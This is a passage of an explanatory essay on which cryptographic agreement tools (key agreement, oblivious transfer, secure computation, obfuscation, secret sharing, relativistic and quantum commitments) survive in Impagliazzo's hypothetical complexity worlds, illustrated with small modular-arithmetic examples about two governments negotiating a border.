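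The difficulty grows with the number of parties. If 1,000 organisations all want to talk to one another privately, they need 499,500 keys, one for each pair. With a trusted intermediary, they need only 1,000, because each organisation shares one key with the intermediary. When two organisations want to talk, the intermediary generates a fresh key and sends it to each of them, encrypted with the key that organisation already shares with the intermediary.

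The AI Frontiers guest commentary *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) describes such a system for the internet. Friends could set up a messaging app by scanning a code from each other's phones. For websites, people would sign up with an intermediary and receive a physical key, similar to a SIM card, which already holds a secret shared with the mobile operator. Browsers could hide the change from most users.

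However, the intermediary would gain power over users. He would know every key, so he could read all conversations, send encrypted messages in other people's names and cut users off. A government could order him to do any of these things. AI Frontiers compares this with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US government proposed in the 1990s. The government would have held the keys.

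Signatures, which survive in Minicrypt, can prevent the forgeries. If two governments have exchanged public keys through their embassies, the intermediary cannot sign a troop withdrawal in either one's name. But signatures don't keep messages secret, and an intermediary who stores the encryption keys can still read a negotiation thirty years later without either side noticing.

The commentary suggests dividing the role among five providers in different countries, so that reconstructing a key requires the cooperation of any three. In a simpler arrangement, each of the five sends a random string to Alice and Bob, who XOR the five strings to form the key. Even four dishonest providers learn nothing about this key, but a single provider can block the conversation by refusing to take part. The three-out-of-five version still works if two providers refuse, but three dishonest ones can read everything.

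An intermediary does not provide everything else that Minicrypt lacks. Impagliazzo adds that people in Minicrypt could not hold secure elections over a public channel, and that nobody knows how they could have anonymous digital money.

### Agreeing on a key with Diffie–Hellman

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a protocol in 1976 that seems to put Eve at a much greater disadvantage than Merkle's does. Their protocol uses the same powers as Pedersen's commitment, so numbers modulo 23 can illustrate it too.

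Alice picks the secret exponent 3 and sends 2^3 = 8. Bob picks 7, computes 2^7 = 128, and sends the remainder, 13. Alice raises Bob's number to her exponent and gets 13^3 = 2,197, which leaves a remainder of 12. Bob raises Alice's number to his exponent and also gets a remainder of 12, because both results have the same remainder as 2^21. Eve has seen 8 and 13 but knows neither exponent.

With a modulus of 2,048 bits, Alice and Bob each need a few thousand multiplications, while the best published attacks for ordinary computers take more than polynomial time. The usual security assumption is slightly stronger than assuming that exponents are hard to find. As stated in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020), it is that no efficient observer can tell the triple (g^x, g^y, g^(xy)) from (g^x, g^y, g^z), where g is a base and x, y and z are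 random exponents.

The protocol works because Alice and Bob can apply their exponents in either order, which a function that only scrambles its input does not allow. But structure that helps the users may also help an attacker. Impagliazzo warned in 1995 that if factoring and finding exponents both became easy, no candidate for public-key cryptography would remain. His warning overlooked Robert McEliece's 1978 scheme, which uses error-correcting codes, and researchers have since added lattice-based schemes.

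### Oblivious transfer

Key agreement protects Alice and Bob from Eve, but not from each other. The basic tool for that is oblivious transfer. Alice has two messages, and Bob receives the one he chooses. Alice does not learn which one he chose, and Bob learns nothing about the other message.

*Oblivious Transfer*, an informal note, explains one method in terms of locks that come off in any order. To lock a number, a party raises it to a secret exponent, and to unlock it, raises the result to a matching exponent. Among the powers of 2 modulo 23, the exponents 3 and 4 undo each other, because 3 · 4 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. So do 2 and 6. Suppose Alice's messages are 4 and 9, and Bob wants the second:

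1. Alice locks both with the exponent 3 and sends 4^3 and 9^3, which leave remainders of 18 and 16.
2. Bob takes the 16, adds his own lock with the exponent 2 and sends 16^2 = 256, which leaves 3.
3. Alice removes her lock with the exponent 4 and sends back 3^4 = 81, which leaves 12.
4. Bob removes his lock with the exponent 6. The number 12^6 leaves 9, the message he wanted.

Alice receives only the number 3. Bob would also have sent 3 if he had wanted the first message and used the exponent 5, since 18^5 leaves a remainder of 3. For each of the two messages, exactly one exponent gives 3, so Alice could not work out his choice even with unlimited computing power.

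Bob still has the locked 18, but he doesn't know Alice's exponent. With numbers of realistic size, the Diffie–Hellman assumption implies that he cannot even test a guess about the other message. In practice, Alice would transfer two random keys and encrypt the real messages with them, because equal messages would otherwise look equal when locked.

### Computing a joint result

With oblivious transfer, the two governments from the border dispute can find out whether their positions overlap. Suppose the south would concede a demilitarised zone of at most 5 kilometres, and the north needs at least 6. Both have agreed to consider only whole numbers of kilometres from 1 to 8.

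The south writes down its answer to each possible demand, "yes" for 1 to 5 and "no" for 6 to 8. The north uses an oblivious transfer with eight messages instead of two to get the sixth answer, reads "no" and tells the south. The north learns only what the result implies, that the south's limit is below 6, and not whether it is 5 or 1. The south likewise learns only that the north needs more than 5.

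A list like this becomes too long when the inputs are large. For a 32-bit number, it would have more than four billion entries. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson avoided the problem in 1987 by breaking the calculation into operations on single bits and using a short list for each.

They split every bit of the calculation into two shares, one for each side. Each share on its own looks random, and the bit is 1 if the shares differ. To XOR two bits, each side just XORs its own shares. An AND, which gives 1 only if both bits are 1, requires a transfer. Suppose the north's shares of the two bits are 1 and 0. It picks a random share for the result, say 1, and prepares an entry for each pair of shares that the south might hold:

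| South's shares | The two bits | Their AND | Entry for the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |

The south uses oblivious transfer to obtain the entry for its own shares and keeps it as its share of the result. Neither side knows the result, but they can use their shares of it in the next operation. At the end they reveal only their shares of the final answer. Comparing two 32-bit numbers takes 32 such ANDs, so 32 transfers, each with four one-bit entries, replace the list of four billion.

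Andrew Yao's method from 1986 needs fewer rounds of messages. One side draws two random keys for every bit of the calculation, one for 0 and one for 1. For each operation, it takes the four possible combinations of input bits and encrypts the key for each result under the matching pair of input keys. The other side receives the keys for its own input bits by oblivious transfer and can decrypt exactly one of the four encryptions per operation. Only the transfers need tools that Minicrypt lacks, because the rest is encryption with short keys.

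So far both sides have followed the protocol and only tried to learn more from what they saw. To stop either side from breaking the protocol, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson make each side commit to its input and random bits and prove in zero knowledge that every message follows from them. Joe Kilian showed in 1988 that oblivious transfer is enough for secure joint computation even when one side cheats, without any other assumption.

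None of these methods can verify that an input is true. The north could claim to need 8 kilometres when 6 would do. If the south agreed to repeat the test, the north could try different demands and find the south's exact limit after three runs, or after 32 runs for a 32-bit number. The side that learns the result first can also refuse to pass it on.

### Two floors of Cryptomania

Oblivious transfer can be used to build key agreement. Alice draws two random messages, Bob publicly announces that he will choose the first, and they use that message as their key. If Bob secretly chose the second message instead, the conversation would not reveal the first to him, so it would not reveal it to Eve either. If Eve could extract the first message whenever Bob chose it, Alice could run Eve's method on the conversation and check whether it returned the first message. This would tell her which message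 Bob had chosen, which oblivious transfer prevents.

The reverse is not known. With public-key encryption, Bob could try to obtain one of two messages by sending Alice two public keys. He would generate one normally and make up the other, so that he had no secret key for it. Alice would encrypt each message under a different key, and Bob could read only one. But this requires fake keys that look genuine. If Alice can recognise a valid public key, she learns Bob's choice, and if Bob has to generate both keys properly, he can read both messages.

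Gertner, Kannan and colleagues (2000) proved in *The relationship between public key encryption and oblivious transfer* that no black-box construction can overcome this in general. They also proved that no black-box construction can turn oblivious transfer into public-key encryption, in which Bob publishes one key and anyone can then send him encrypted messages. This does not contradict the key agreement above, which may require a longer exchange of messages.

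Mahmoody, Maji and Prabhakaran (2013) went further in *On the Power of Public-key Encryption in Secure Computation*, showing that for any fixed function of two inputs from a small range, public-key encryption used as a black box helps two distrustful parties no more than a commitment does. If Cryptomania offered only public-key encryption, the two governments could talk privately but might still need a trusted third party to compare their limits.

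So far, nobody has had to settle for key agreement without joint computation. Impagliazzo observed in 1995 that all known key agreement protocols used trapdoor functions, which become easy to invert for anyone who knows a secret about them. Trapdoor functions also make almost every other cryptographic task possible. The Diffie–Hellman exponents above, for example, gave both key agreement and oblivious transfer.

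### Programs that hide their contents

A stronger form of Cryptomania would also have obfuscation, which turns a program into another that does the same thing but hides how it works. Under the strongest version of obfuscation, a published program would reveal only what someone could learn by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. Boaz Barak and colleagues showed in 2001 that this is impossible in general, because some programs inevitably reveal more. They proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

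This is enough to release a secret only when a condition is met. Suppose a ministry puts a secret text into a program that outputs it only if somebody enters a round trip through Helsgaun's 24,978 Swedish places that is shorter than 855,597 units. No such trip exists, so the program behaves exactly like one that never outputs anything. The obfuscated versions of the two programs must look alike, so nobody can extract the text, even though the ministry's program contains it.

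If the program also accepts trips of exactly 855,597 units, anyone who knows Helsgaun's trip can read the text. Programs with different texts then differ on at least one input, so the definition no longer guarantees that the text stays hidden from everyone else.

The program can release the text to anyone who enters a seed s with G(s) = y, where G is a pseudorandom generator and y was published by an arbitrator who knows the seed. If the ministry used a truly random y instead, no efficient observer would notice, but almost certainly no seed would produce it. The program would then never release anything, so its obfuscated version would hide the text. The real obfuscated program must therefore hide the text just as well from anyone who does not know the seed.

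The condition can combine the arbitrator's seed with anything else that an efficient program can check. A ministry that regrets its promise can refuse to open an ordinary commitment. The obfuscated program would solve this problem, because once the neighbour has it, the neighbour no longer needs the ministry's help. But the program has no clock, so it can open the commitment on 1 June only if somebody reliable publishes a seed that day.

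Most early obfuscators relied on new assumptions that their designers had made up for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of them. Jain and colleagues were the first to rely only on assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons. They use four:

- a version of the Diffie–Hellman assumption
- the hardness of solving linear equations with a small error in every equation
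- the hardness of solving linear equations with large errors in a few of them
- a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits

All four must hold even against attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. The first fails against quantum computers, and the second is a lattice problem, so progress against lattice schemes could affect it. Obfuscation is also far from practical. In 2017, an obfuscated program based on an earlier design took up 11.6 gigabytes, although it only checked whether 32 input bits were all 1.

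### Obfuscation in the other worlds

Obfuscation is also possible if P = NP. The obfuscator outputs the first circuit of the given size, in a fixed order, that computes the same function as the original. Two circuits of the same size and behaviour produce the same output, so nobody can tell which was the original. The obfuscator can find this circuit efficiently by using an NP solver twice, as the chip designer in Algorithmica does. However, this doesn't help the ministry, because anyone can use the solver to find an input that satisfies the program's condition, if one exists, and reveal the text.

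Between these two extremes, obfuscation changes the picture. Komargodski, Moran and colleagues, in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation*, proved that if it exists and NP is hard in the worst case, then one-way functions exist. Let Z be a logical formula that is false for every input, and let f(r) be the result of obfuscating Z with the random bits r. An inverter for f could then decide whether any input makes another formula C of the same size true. It would be enough to obfuscate C and run the inverter on the result:

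- If C is never true, it behaves exactly like Z, so its obfuscated version looks like an output of f. The inverter finds matching random bits about as often as usual.
- If some input makes C true, the same input makes the obfuscated version true. No obfuscated version of Z is ever true, so matching bits do not exist and the inverter has to fail.

Repeating the test a few times distinguishes the two cases. This works for every formula, so an inverter for f would solve an NP-complete problem in the worst case. The argument requires an obfuscator that never changes what a program does. For obfuscators that occasionally make mistakes, Komargodski and colleagues obfuscate the formula twice and estimate how many random strings lead to the same result. Like other results of this kind, their result assumes that NP is hard at all large input lengths.

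Apart from this condition on input lengths, obfuscation therefore cannot exist in Heuristica or Pessiland. It cannot exist in Minicrypt either, because Amit Sahai and Brent Waters showed how to combine it with a one-way function to get public-key encryption. Bob writes a program that encrypts messages with his secret key, obfuscates it and publishes the result. Anyone can use it to encrypt messages to him, but nobody can extract the key. Impagliazzo and Rudich's theorem does not rule this out, because the obfuscator works on the program code of the one-way function. If obfuscation exists, we therefore live either in Algorithmica, where it protects almost nothing, or in Cryptomania.

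## Agreement tools that need no hard problem

Some tools of agreement would survive even a fast algorithm for all NP problems, because they are secure against attackers with unlimited computing power. Each relies instead on another kind of assumption, such as that the parties have met before, that most members of a group are honest, or that a signal needs a certain time to cross a city. These assumptions can fail, but not because of a mathematical discovery.

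### Keeping a message secret and unaltered

Two governments that share a long random string can use it as a one-time pad. An envoy could carry the string across the border on a one-terabyte disk, which holds enough random bits to encrypt about 500 million pages of 2,000 characters. Nobody may copy the disk on the way, and both sides must erase each part of the string after using it.

The pad keeps a message secret but does not protect it from changes. Flipping a bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the message, so an attacker who guesses that a word is "June" can turn it into "July" without knowing the pad. The governments also need a tag, a short number that the sender computes from the message and a shared secret. *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981), by Mark Wegman and Larry Carter, showed how to make tags that even an attacker with unlimited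 computing power cannot forge.

The version that Bernstein describes in *hash127* calculates modulo the prime number p = 2^127 − 1. It splits the message into L blocks of 32 bits, m_1 to m_L. The parties share a secret number r, which they keep, and a fresh secret number k for each message, called the mask. The tag is

t = r^(L+1) + m_1 · r^L + … + m_L · r + k modulo p.

With p = 23, r = 5 and k = 7, the message (3, 11) gives 125 + 75 + 55 + 7 = 262, and the tag is 9, the remainder after dividing by 23. A forger who wants to change the 3 to a 4 must raise the tag by r^2, modulo 23. The mask k hides r, so he has to guess. If he raises the tag by 2, he succeeds when r is 5 or 18 and fails for the other 21 values.

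In general, a forgery passes only if r solves a polynomial equation of degree at most L + 1, which has at most L + 1 solutions. For a message of 2^20 blocks, or about four megabytes, at most about 2^20 of the 2^127 possible values of r let the forgery pass, so its chance of success is at most about 2^(−107), or 6 in 10^33. If messages are up to four gigabytes long and the forger makes 10^15 attempts, Bernstein's bound on the chance that any attempt succeeds is still only 6.3 in 10^15.

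The parties must never reuse a mask. If the messages (3, 11) and (4, 11) had the tags 9 and 11 under the same mask, an eavesdropper could subtract one tag from the other, find r^2 = 2 and conclude that r is 5 or 18. Each message therefore uses 16 bytes of shared secret, however long it is, and the envoy's disk holds enough masks for more than 60 billion messages. In Minicrypt the parties could compute the masks from a short key, but without one-way functions they have to carry the masks across the border.

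A tag convinces the neighbour but not an arbitrator, since both governments can compute it. Revealing the secrets afterwards does not help, because for any message and tag, some mask fits. With r = 5 and the tag 9, the neighbour could claim that the message was (4, 11) and the mask was 5, and the calculation would still work.

### An arbitrator chosen in advance

A tag can convince a third party if the person who presents it does not know the secret used to check it. Rabin and Ben-Or introduced one such method, information checking, in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* (1989).

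Suppose the ministry promises the neighbour that it will withdraw in month s = 6, and both sides have already agreed on an arbitrator. The ministry picks random numbers y and b, with b nonzero, and computes c = s + b · y modulo p. It gives s and y to the neighbour, and b and c to the arbitrator. If p = 23, y = 4 and b = 3, then c = 18.

When a dispute arises, the neighbour shows the arbitrator the numbers 6 and 4, and the arbitrator confirms that 6 + 3 · 4 = 18. To claim 7 instead, the neighbour would have to present y = 19, since 7 + 3 · 19 leaves a remainder of 18. But he doesn't know b, so he has only one chance in 22 of guessing right. Before the dispute, the arbitrator knows nothing about the month, because every value of s fits his two numbers with some y.

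The ministry could cheat by giving the arbitrator a wrong c, so that he rejects the genuine promise. To prevent this, the ministry has to prepare, say, 40 sets of numbers for the same s. The neighbour picks 20 at random, asks the arbitrator to reveal his half of each, and checks them. The arbitrator later accepts the promise if any of the other 20 sets fits. The cheating works only if the 20 revealed sets are all correct and the other 20 are all wrong, which happens at most once in 138 billion attempts. This bound comes from counting the neighbour's possible choices, so it needs no hard problem. Both sides still have to trust the arbitrator, however. If he tells the neighbour his secret numbers, the neighbour can forge promises.

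### Signatures for a fixed circle of verifiers

Chaum and Roijakkers (1991), in *Unconditionally-Secure Digital Signatures*, extended this kind of security to a group in which any member can convince any other that a signature is genuine. The group must be fixed in advance. Each verifier needs a secret, because a forger with unlimited time can forge any signature that the public can check. The secrets must also differ, or one verifier could forge signatures that another would accept. *Multiparty Quantum Signature Schemes* (2015) concludes that a secure scheme with a finite number of possible signatures can serve only a finite number of participants.

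Later schemes, such as the one by Amiri, Abidin and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Unconditionally Secure Signatures Using Universal Hashing*, are built from tags. Wright, Abadi and Puthoor (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices*, adapt it for several officials who must sign together. With a single signer and v verifiers, it works as follows:

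1. The signer gives each verifier v · k secret functions of the form a · m + b modulo p, where k is a security parameter such as 100.
2. Each verifier keeps k of his functions and secretly passes k to each of the others.
3. To sign m, the signer publishes the values of all v² · k functions at m.
4. Each verifier checks the values of the v · k functions he now holds and accepts if enough of them are right.

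After the exchange, the signer doesn't know which verifier holds which function, so she cannot target one verifier with wrong values to make a signature that the neighbour accepts and a court rejects. A verifier who wants to forge a signature doesn't know the functions that honest verifiers kept or exchanged with one another.

The signer can still spoil a few values at random and hope that one verifier finds slightly more errors than another. The first verifier therefore sets a strict limit on errors, and each later one tolerates a few more. The number of limits determines how many times a signature can be passed on with guaranteed acceptance. In *Unconditionally secure digital signatures implemented in an 8-user quantum network* (2022), the guarantee covered one transfer. The scheme offers no security if more than half of the participants are dishonest.

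With k = 100 and p = 2^127 − 1, a signature for 20 verifiers contains 40,000 values and takes up about 635 kilobytes. For 1,000 verifiers, it would be 1.6 gigabytes. Computing time is a smaller problem. For 20 verifiers, Wright and colleagues measured about 45 milliseconds for an official's share of a signature and 145 milliseconds for verification on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer.

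Each set of functions works for only one message. Other constructions, including one that Colleen Swanson and Douglas Stinson published in 2011, allow more, but they too need secrets that grow with use. The definition in *Must the Communication Graph of MPC Protocols be an Expander?* (2023) therefore fixes in advance how many signatures the signer may produce and how many checks the verifiers may make. Adding a verifier later requires new exchanges among many of the participants, according to *Advances in Quantum Cryptography* (2019). If the parties appoint an arbitrator only after a dispute has begun, he can ask the enrolled verifiers for their verdicts but cannot check the signature himself.

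### Seven keepers and a sealed date

If the date of withdrawal must stay secret until it arrives, the ministry can divide it among several keepers. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) uses the fact that three points determine a polynomial of degree 2, but two do not. To share the secret 6, the ministry picks two random coefficients, say 4 and 9, and calculates f(x) = 6 + 4x + 9x² modulo 23. Keepers 1 to 7 receive the values f(1) to f(7), which are 19, 4, 7, 5, 21, 9 and 15.

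Any three keepers can recover the secret, f(0). For keepers 1, 2 and 3 the formula is 3 · f(1) − 3 · f(2) + f(3), which gives 57 − 12 + 7 = 52 and leaves a remainder of 6. Keepers 1 and 2 alone learn nothing about the secret, because each possible secret corresponds to exactly one value that keeper 3 might hold. If the secret were 7, for example, he would hold 8 instead of 7. The keepers can open the secret on 1 June even if the ministry refuses to help.

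A dishonest ministry could hand out pieces that do not lie on one polynomial, so that different groups of keepers would recover different dates. In 1988, Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson prevented this by having the ministry fill in a seven-by-seven table in which every row and every column follows a polynomial of degree 2. Each keeper gets one row and the matching column. Any two keepers can then compare the entries where their rows and columns cross, without learning anything new. If the entries differ, the ministry has to settle the complaint publicly. The keepers reject the promise if too many complaints remain, and if they accept it, the ministry is bound to one date.

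Keepers can also lie when they open the secret. If two of the seven do, the five honest pieces still fit the right polynomial. Any other polynomial of degree 2 fits at most four pieces, two honest and two false, so the right one is easy to recognise. Asharov and Lindell (2011), in *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation*, supplied the missing full proof that the 1988 protocol tolerates malicious keepers with no chance of error, as long as they make up less than one third of the total.

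If three of seven keepers are malicious, the polynomial needs degree 3, or those three could combine their pieces to read the secret. But a false polynomial can then pass through three honest pieces and three false ones, while the right one may pass through only the four honest pieces. Rabin and Ben-Or solved this with information checking, which gives each keeper secret numbers for checking everyone else's pieces and rejecting false ones. Their protocol tolerates any minority of malicious keepers. It has a small chance of error, which no protocol can avoid when a third or more of the keepers are malicious.

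They also need a broadcast channel, such as a public meeting that all keepers attend, so that everyone receives the same message and knows who sent it. Without one, keepers may be unable to tell who is lying. Suppose Anna tells Ben "June" and Clara "July", and Ben truthfully tells Clara that he heard "June". Clara cannot know whether Anna gave different answers or Ben misquoted her. Keepers can resolve such contradictions by exchanging more messages only if fewer than a third of them are malicious. Seven keepers can tolerate two malicious ones with private lines alone, and three if they also have a broadcast channel.

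A security proof that assumes no hard problem can still contain a mistake. *Efficient Multiparty Computations with Dishonest Minority* (Cramer, 1998) reported that part of Rabin and Ben-Or's protocol was insecure against an attacker who chooses which keepers to corrupt while the protocol runs, and presented a repaired version.

If four of the seven conspire, they can read the date early without leaving a trace. The limits also assume that keepers fail independently, so seven offices that all rely on copies of one AI system may give less protection than seven independent keepers.

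### Letting the keepers calculate

The same keepers can find out whether the two governments' positions on the demilitarised zone overlap, without using oblivious transfer or learning either position. Each government shares its figure among them. To add two shared numbers, each keeper adds his two pieces. Multiplication is harder because the products of the pieces lie on a polynomial of twice the degree. The keepers share their products among themselves again and combine the new pieces to restore the original degree. With additions and multiplications, they can carry out any calculation and reveal only the result.

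If the keepers follow the protocol and only snoop, up to three of the seven can pool their pieces without learning anything. The polynomials then have degree 3, so the products of the keepers' pieces lie on a polynomial of degree 6, which seven points are just enough to determine. The protocol tolerates as many malicious keepers as sharing does, two without a broadcast channel and three with one.

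An honest majority also ensures that both governments get the answer. In a two-party protocol, the side that learns the result first can withhold it, and Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no such protocol can prevent this in general. Asharov's *Foundations of Secure Computation* (2014) describes exceptions, including the greater-than comparison for a limited range of numbers, which is what the governments need. The two-party protocols for these exceptions rely on hard problems, but the keepers do not.

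Sometimes a single helper is enough, and the helper can leave before the protocol begins. Ronald Rivest proposed such a helper, called a trusted initialiser, for both commitments and oblivious transfer.

The helper can use the numbers from information checking to set up a commitment. He gives the sender random numbers s and y, and gives the receiver b and c = s + b · y. To commit to m, the sender announces m + s modulo p. To open the commitment, she reveals s and y, and the receiver checks that c = s + b · y.

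For oblivious transfer, the helper gives Alice two random strings and gives Bob one of them, without telling Alice which. Bob wants one of Alice's two messages. If his string is in the same position as that message, he asks Alice to encrypt the messages with the strings in order. Otherwise, he asks her to swap the strings. Alice doesn't know which string he has, so she can't learn from his request which message he wants. By Kilian's theorem, enough of these transfers allow any joint computation between two parties. But a helper who secretly keeps a copy of the strings can read everything.

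### Commitments that rely on the speed of light

Two distrustful parties can also do without a helper if each has agents at two distant sites. In *Practical relativistic bit commitment*, Lunghi and Kaniewski (2014) trace the idea of split agents to 1988. The method is secure only if one side's agents cannot communicate with each other at critical moments. Adrian Kent suggested in 1999 that distance and exact timing could prevent such communication, because no signal travels faster than light.

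Suppose the ministry's two agents agree on a secret random string *a* beforehand. At the first site, the neighbour's agent sends a random string *x*. The ministry's agent replies with *a* to commit to 0, or with *x* XOR *a* to commit to 1. If *x* = 1011 and *a* = 0110, the reply is 0110 for 0 or 1101 for 1. Either reply looks random to the neighbour.

To open the commitment, the ministry's agent at the second site reveals a. If the reply was 0110 and he wants to open the commitment as 1, he has to claim that a was 1101. He needs x to work this out, but he doesn't know x, and no signal from the first site can reach him in time. With strings of 128 bits, he has one chance in 2^128 of guessing right.

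Light takes 23 microseconds to travel seven kilometres, so this commitment would expire almost at once. To extend it, the agent at the second site commits to the string *a* instead of revealing it. The agent at the first site then commits to the string used in that step, and the agents keep alternating this way until the ministry opens the last commitment.

The first security proof for this chain required the strings to grow exponentially with the number of rounds, and the accompanying experiment lasted 2 milliseconds. *Arbitrarily long relativistic bit commitment* (Chakraborty, Chailloux and Leverrier, 2015) gives a much better bound, under which the chance of cheating grows only in proportion to the number of rounds.

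This made long commitments feasible. Verbanis, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *24-Hour Relativistic Bit Commitment*, kept a single bit committed for a day between two sites in Geneva. Each reply had to arrive within 3 microseconds, and the agents completed about five billion rounds. Checking the record then took an ordinary computer 72 hours. The first row of the table describes this experiment, and the others are calculations from the same paper:

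| Distance between sites | Duration | Data | Chance of cheating, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 km | 24 hours | 162 GB | 7.8 in 10^10 |
| 7 km | 1 year | 59,362 GB | 2.8 in 10^7 |
| 10,000 km | 24 hours | 0.2 GB | 1 in 10^12 |
| 10,000 km | 1 year | 81 GB | 3.9 in 10^10 |

Greater distances need fewer rounds because light takes longer to travel between the sites.

In the original protocol, a single network failure can end the commitment. *Robust Relativistic Bit Commitment* (Chakraborty, Chailloux and Leverrier, 2016) adds a third agent on each side so that the commitment can survive such failures. But the ministry can still block the opening if it stops replying. The record also proves nothing to an arbitrator who was not at the sites, because anyone who knows all the strings can write a consistent record for either bit.

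The security proofs for the 24-hour experiment cover only classical attacks, so they do not rule out cheating by agents who share entangled quantum particles. The known relativistic commitments also do not lead to joint computation in the usual way, which uses commitments and quantum messages to build oblivious transfer. That construction requires every unopened commitment to have a definite value, and *Relativistic quantum cryptography* (2015) shows that the relativistic schemes it considers do not meet this condition.

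### Noisy lines and sealed devices

A bad telephone line can also be the basis for a commitment. Suppose a line flips each bit with 10 per cent probability, and neither side can change this. The sender transmits 10,000 random bits. She doesn't know which bits the line flipped, and the receiver doesn't know exactly what she sent.

The receiver then chooses a random hash function, and she sends him about 3,500 check bits computed from her string. She hides the bit she is committing to by XORing it with another random hash of the string. Because of the noise, the receiver lacks about 4,700 bits of information about the string, so the check bits are not enough for him to work it out.

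To open the commitment, she reveals the string, and he counts the bits that differ from what he received. He expects about 1,000, give or take 30. If she changes 250 bits, the count rises by about 200, and he notices. If she changes fewer, the new string almost certainly fails to match the check bits.

The scheme depends on the noise being real. A receiver with secretly better equipment could read the string. A sender who can transmit more clearly than she admits could change several hundred bits and still produce the expected number of differences.

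A tamper-proof device could do more than a noisy line. If the device has a clock and a reliable power supply, the ministry can store the date in it and hand it to the neighbour. The device will then display the date on 1 June, even if the ministry has changed its mind.

Such devices could also turn tags into signatures. The ministry's device computes tags, while everyone else's devices contain the same secrets but can only check whether a tag is valid. An arbitrator appointed after the dispute could use one if he trusts its manufacturer. However, anyone who opens a single device learns the secrets and can sign as the ministry, so each additional device adds risk. When a secret is divided among keepers, an attacker has to corrupt several of them to recover it.

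### Depositing the text with witnesses

If the promise is not secret, the parties need no cryptography. They can sign several paper copies in front of witnesses and deposit them with archives in different countries. An arbitrator who joins the dispute later can compare the copies and question the witnesses. Unlike with signatures for a fixed set of verifiers, he does not need a key, and the parties do not have to know in advance who he will be.

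This works as long as most of the archives are honest and at least some of their copies survive. If five archives hold copies and one replaces June with July, the other four expose the change. The witnesses should meet the signatories and later testify in person, since computers in Algorithmica could imitate any of them over a video link.

The same method works for secret promises if the ministry seals each copy in an envelope, but any archive can open its copy. The ministry can instead encrypt the text with a one-time pad, deposit the encrypted version openly with every archive and divide the pad among the keepers. It then doesn't have to prove anything about the text until 1 June, when the keepers release the pad and anyone can read the promise.

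## Quantum commitments and signatures in a world where P equals NP

The five worlds assume that everyone computes and communicates classically. If honest parties can also prepare and send quantum states, some tools of agreement might survive even in Algorithmica.

The polarisation of a single photon can carry a bit in either of two bases: horizontal for 0 and vertical for 1, or 45 degrees for 0 and 135 degrees for 1. A receiver who measures in the sender's basis reads the bit correctly. If he measures in the other basis, he gets a random result and destroys the original polarisation. He cannot copy the photon first and try both bases, because no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state.

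### Keys from photons

In 1984 Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard used this effect for quantum key distribution:

1. Alice sends Bob random bits as photons and picks one of the two bases at random for each.
2. Bob measures each photon in a basis that he picks at random.
3. Over an ordinary line, they tell each other their bases and keep only the bits for which the bases agree, about half.
4. They compare some of these bits openly and use the rest as their key.

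If Eve measures a photon in transit and sends Bob a replacement, she picks the wrong basis half the time, and Bob's result is then random, so a quarter of the intercepted bits that Alice and Bob keep will be wrong. If she intercepts every photon, the chance that 100 compared bits all agree is 0.75^100, or about 3 in 10^13. If she intercepts only a few, she learns little, and Alice and Bob can hash the key to a shorter one that she knows practically nothing about.

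The method needs no hard problem, but *Quantum Cryptography in Algorithmica* (Kretschmer, Qian and colleagues, 2022) points out that it does need an authenticated channel for the ordinary messages. Without one, Eve could pose as Bob to Alice and as Alice to Bob, and agree on a separate key with each. The tags from the previous section provide authentication in every world, but they require a short shared secret. Two governments that have exchanged such a secret can keep extending it, using part of each new key for the next round of tags, and no longer need the envoy's disk.

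In Minicrypt, signatures can do the same job for parties who have never met, as long as each has the other's genuine public key. A forger who breaks the signatures years later still cannot read the old messages, because the signatures only had to be secure while the parties were creating the key.

### Why physics alone cannot seal an envelope

Bennett and Brassard also described a quantum commitment. Alice commits to 0 by sending photons with random horizontal or vertical polarisations, and to 1 by sending photons with random diagonal polarisations. Bob measures each photon in a random basis. To open the commitment, Alice announces all the polarisations, and Bob compares them with his results for the photons he measured in the basis she claims.

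Bob cannot learn the bit early, because a random photon looks the same in either basis. If Alice sent horizontal and vertical photons but later claims she used the diagonal basis, she has to guess Bob's diagonal results. If he measured 50 photons in that basis, she succeeds about once in 10^15 attempts.

But Alice can cheat with entangled pairs of photons. If she and Bob measure the two halves of a pair in the same basis, whichever it is, they always get perpendicular results. She sends Bob one half of each pair and keeps the other. When she opens the commitment, she chooses a bit, measures her halves in the matching basis and announces the polarisations Bob must have found. Lo and Chau, in *Is Quantum Bit Commitment Really Possible?*, note that Bennett and Brassard already knew of this attack. Later designers believed they had avoided it.

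In 1997, Mayers's *Unconditionally secure quantum bit commitment is impossible* and Lo and Chau's *Why quantum bit commitment and ideal quantum coin tossing are impossible* used the same argument to show that no quantum bit commitment can be unconditionally secure. Alice postpones all her measurements, so that she and Bob hold two halves of one joint quantum state. This state can be written as a weighted sum of pairs, each with one state on Alice's side and one on Bob's. Bob's half alone determines the weights and his state in each pair. If the commitment hides the bit perfectly, Bob's half is the same for 0 and 1. The two joint states then differ only in Alice's members of the pairs, so she can change the committed bit by acting on her half alone.

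Imperfect hiding does not help much. The fidelity F, a number between 0 and 1, measures how similar Bob's half of the quantum state for a commitment to 0 is to his half for a commitment to 1. If Bob always accepts an honest opening, Alice can open a commitment to 0 as 1 with probability at least F², which is at least 98 per cent when F = 0.99.

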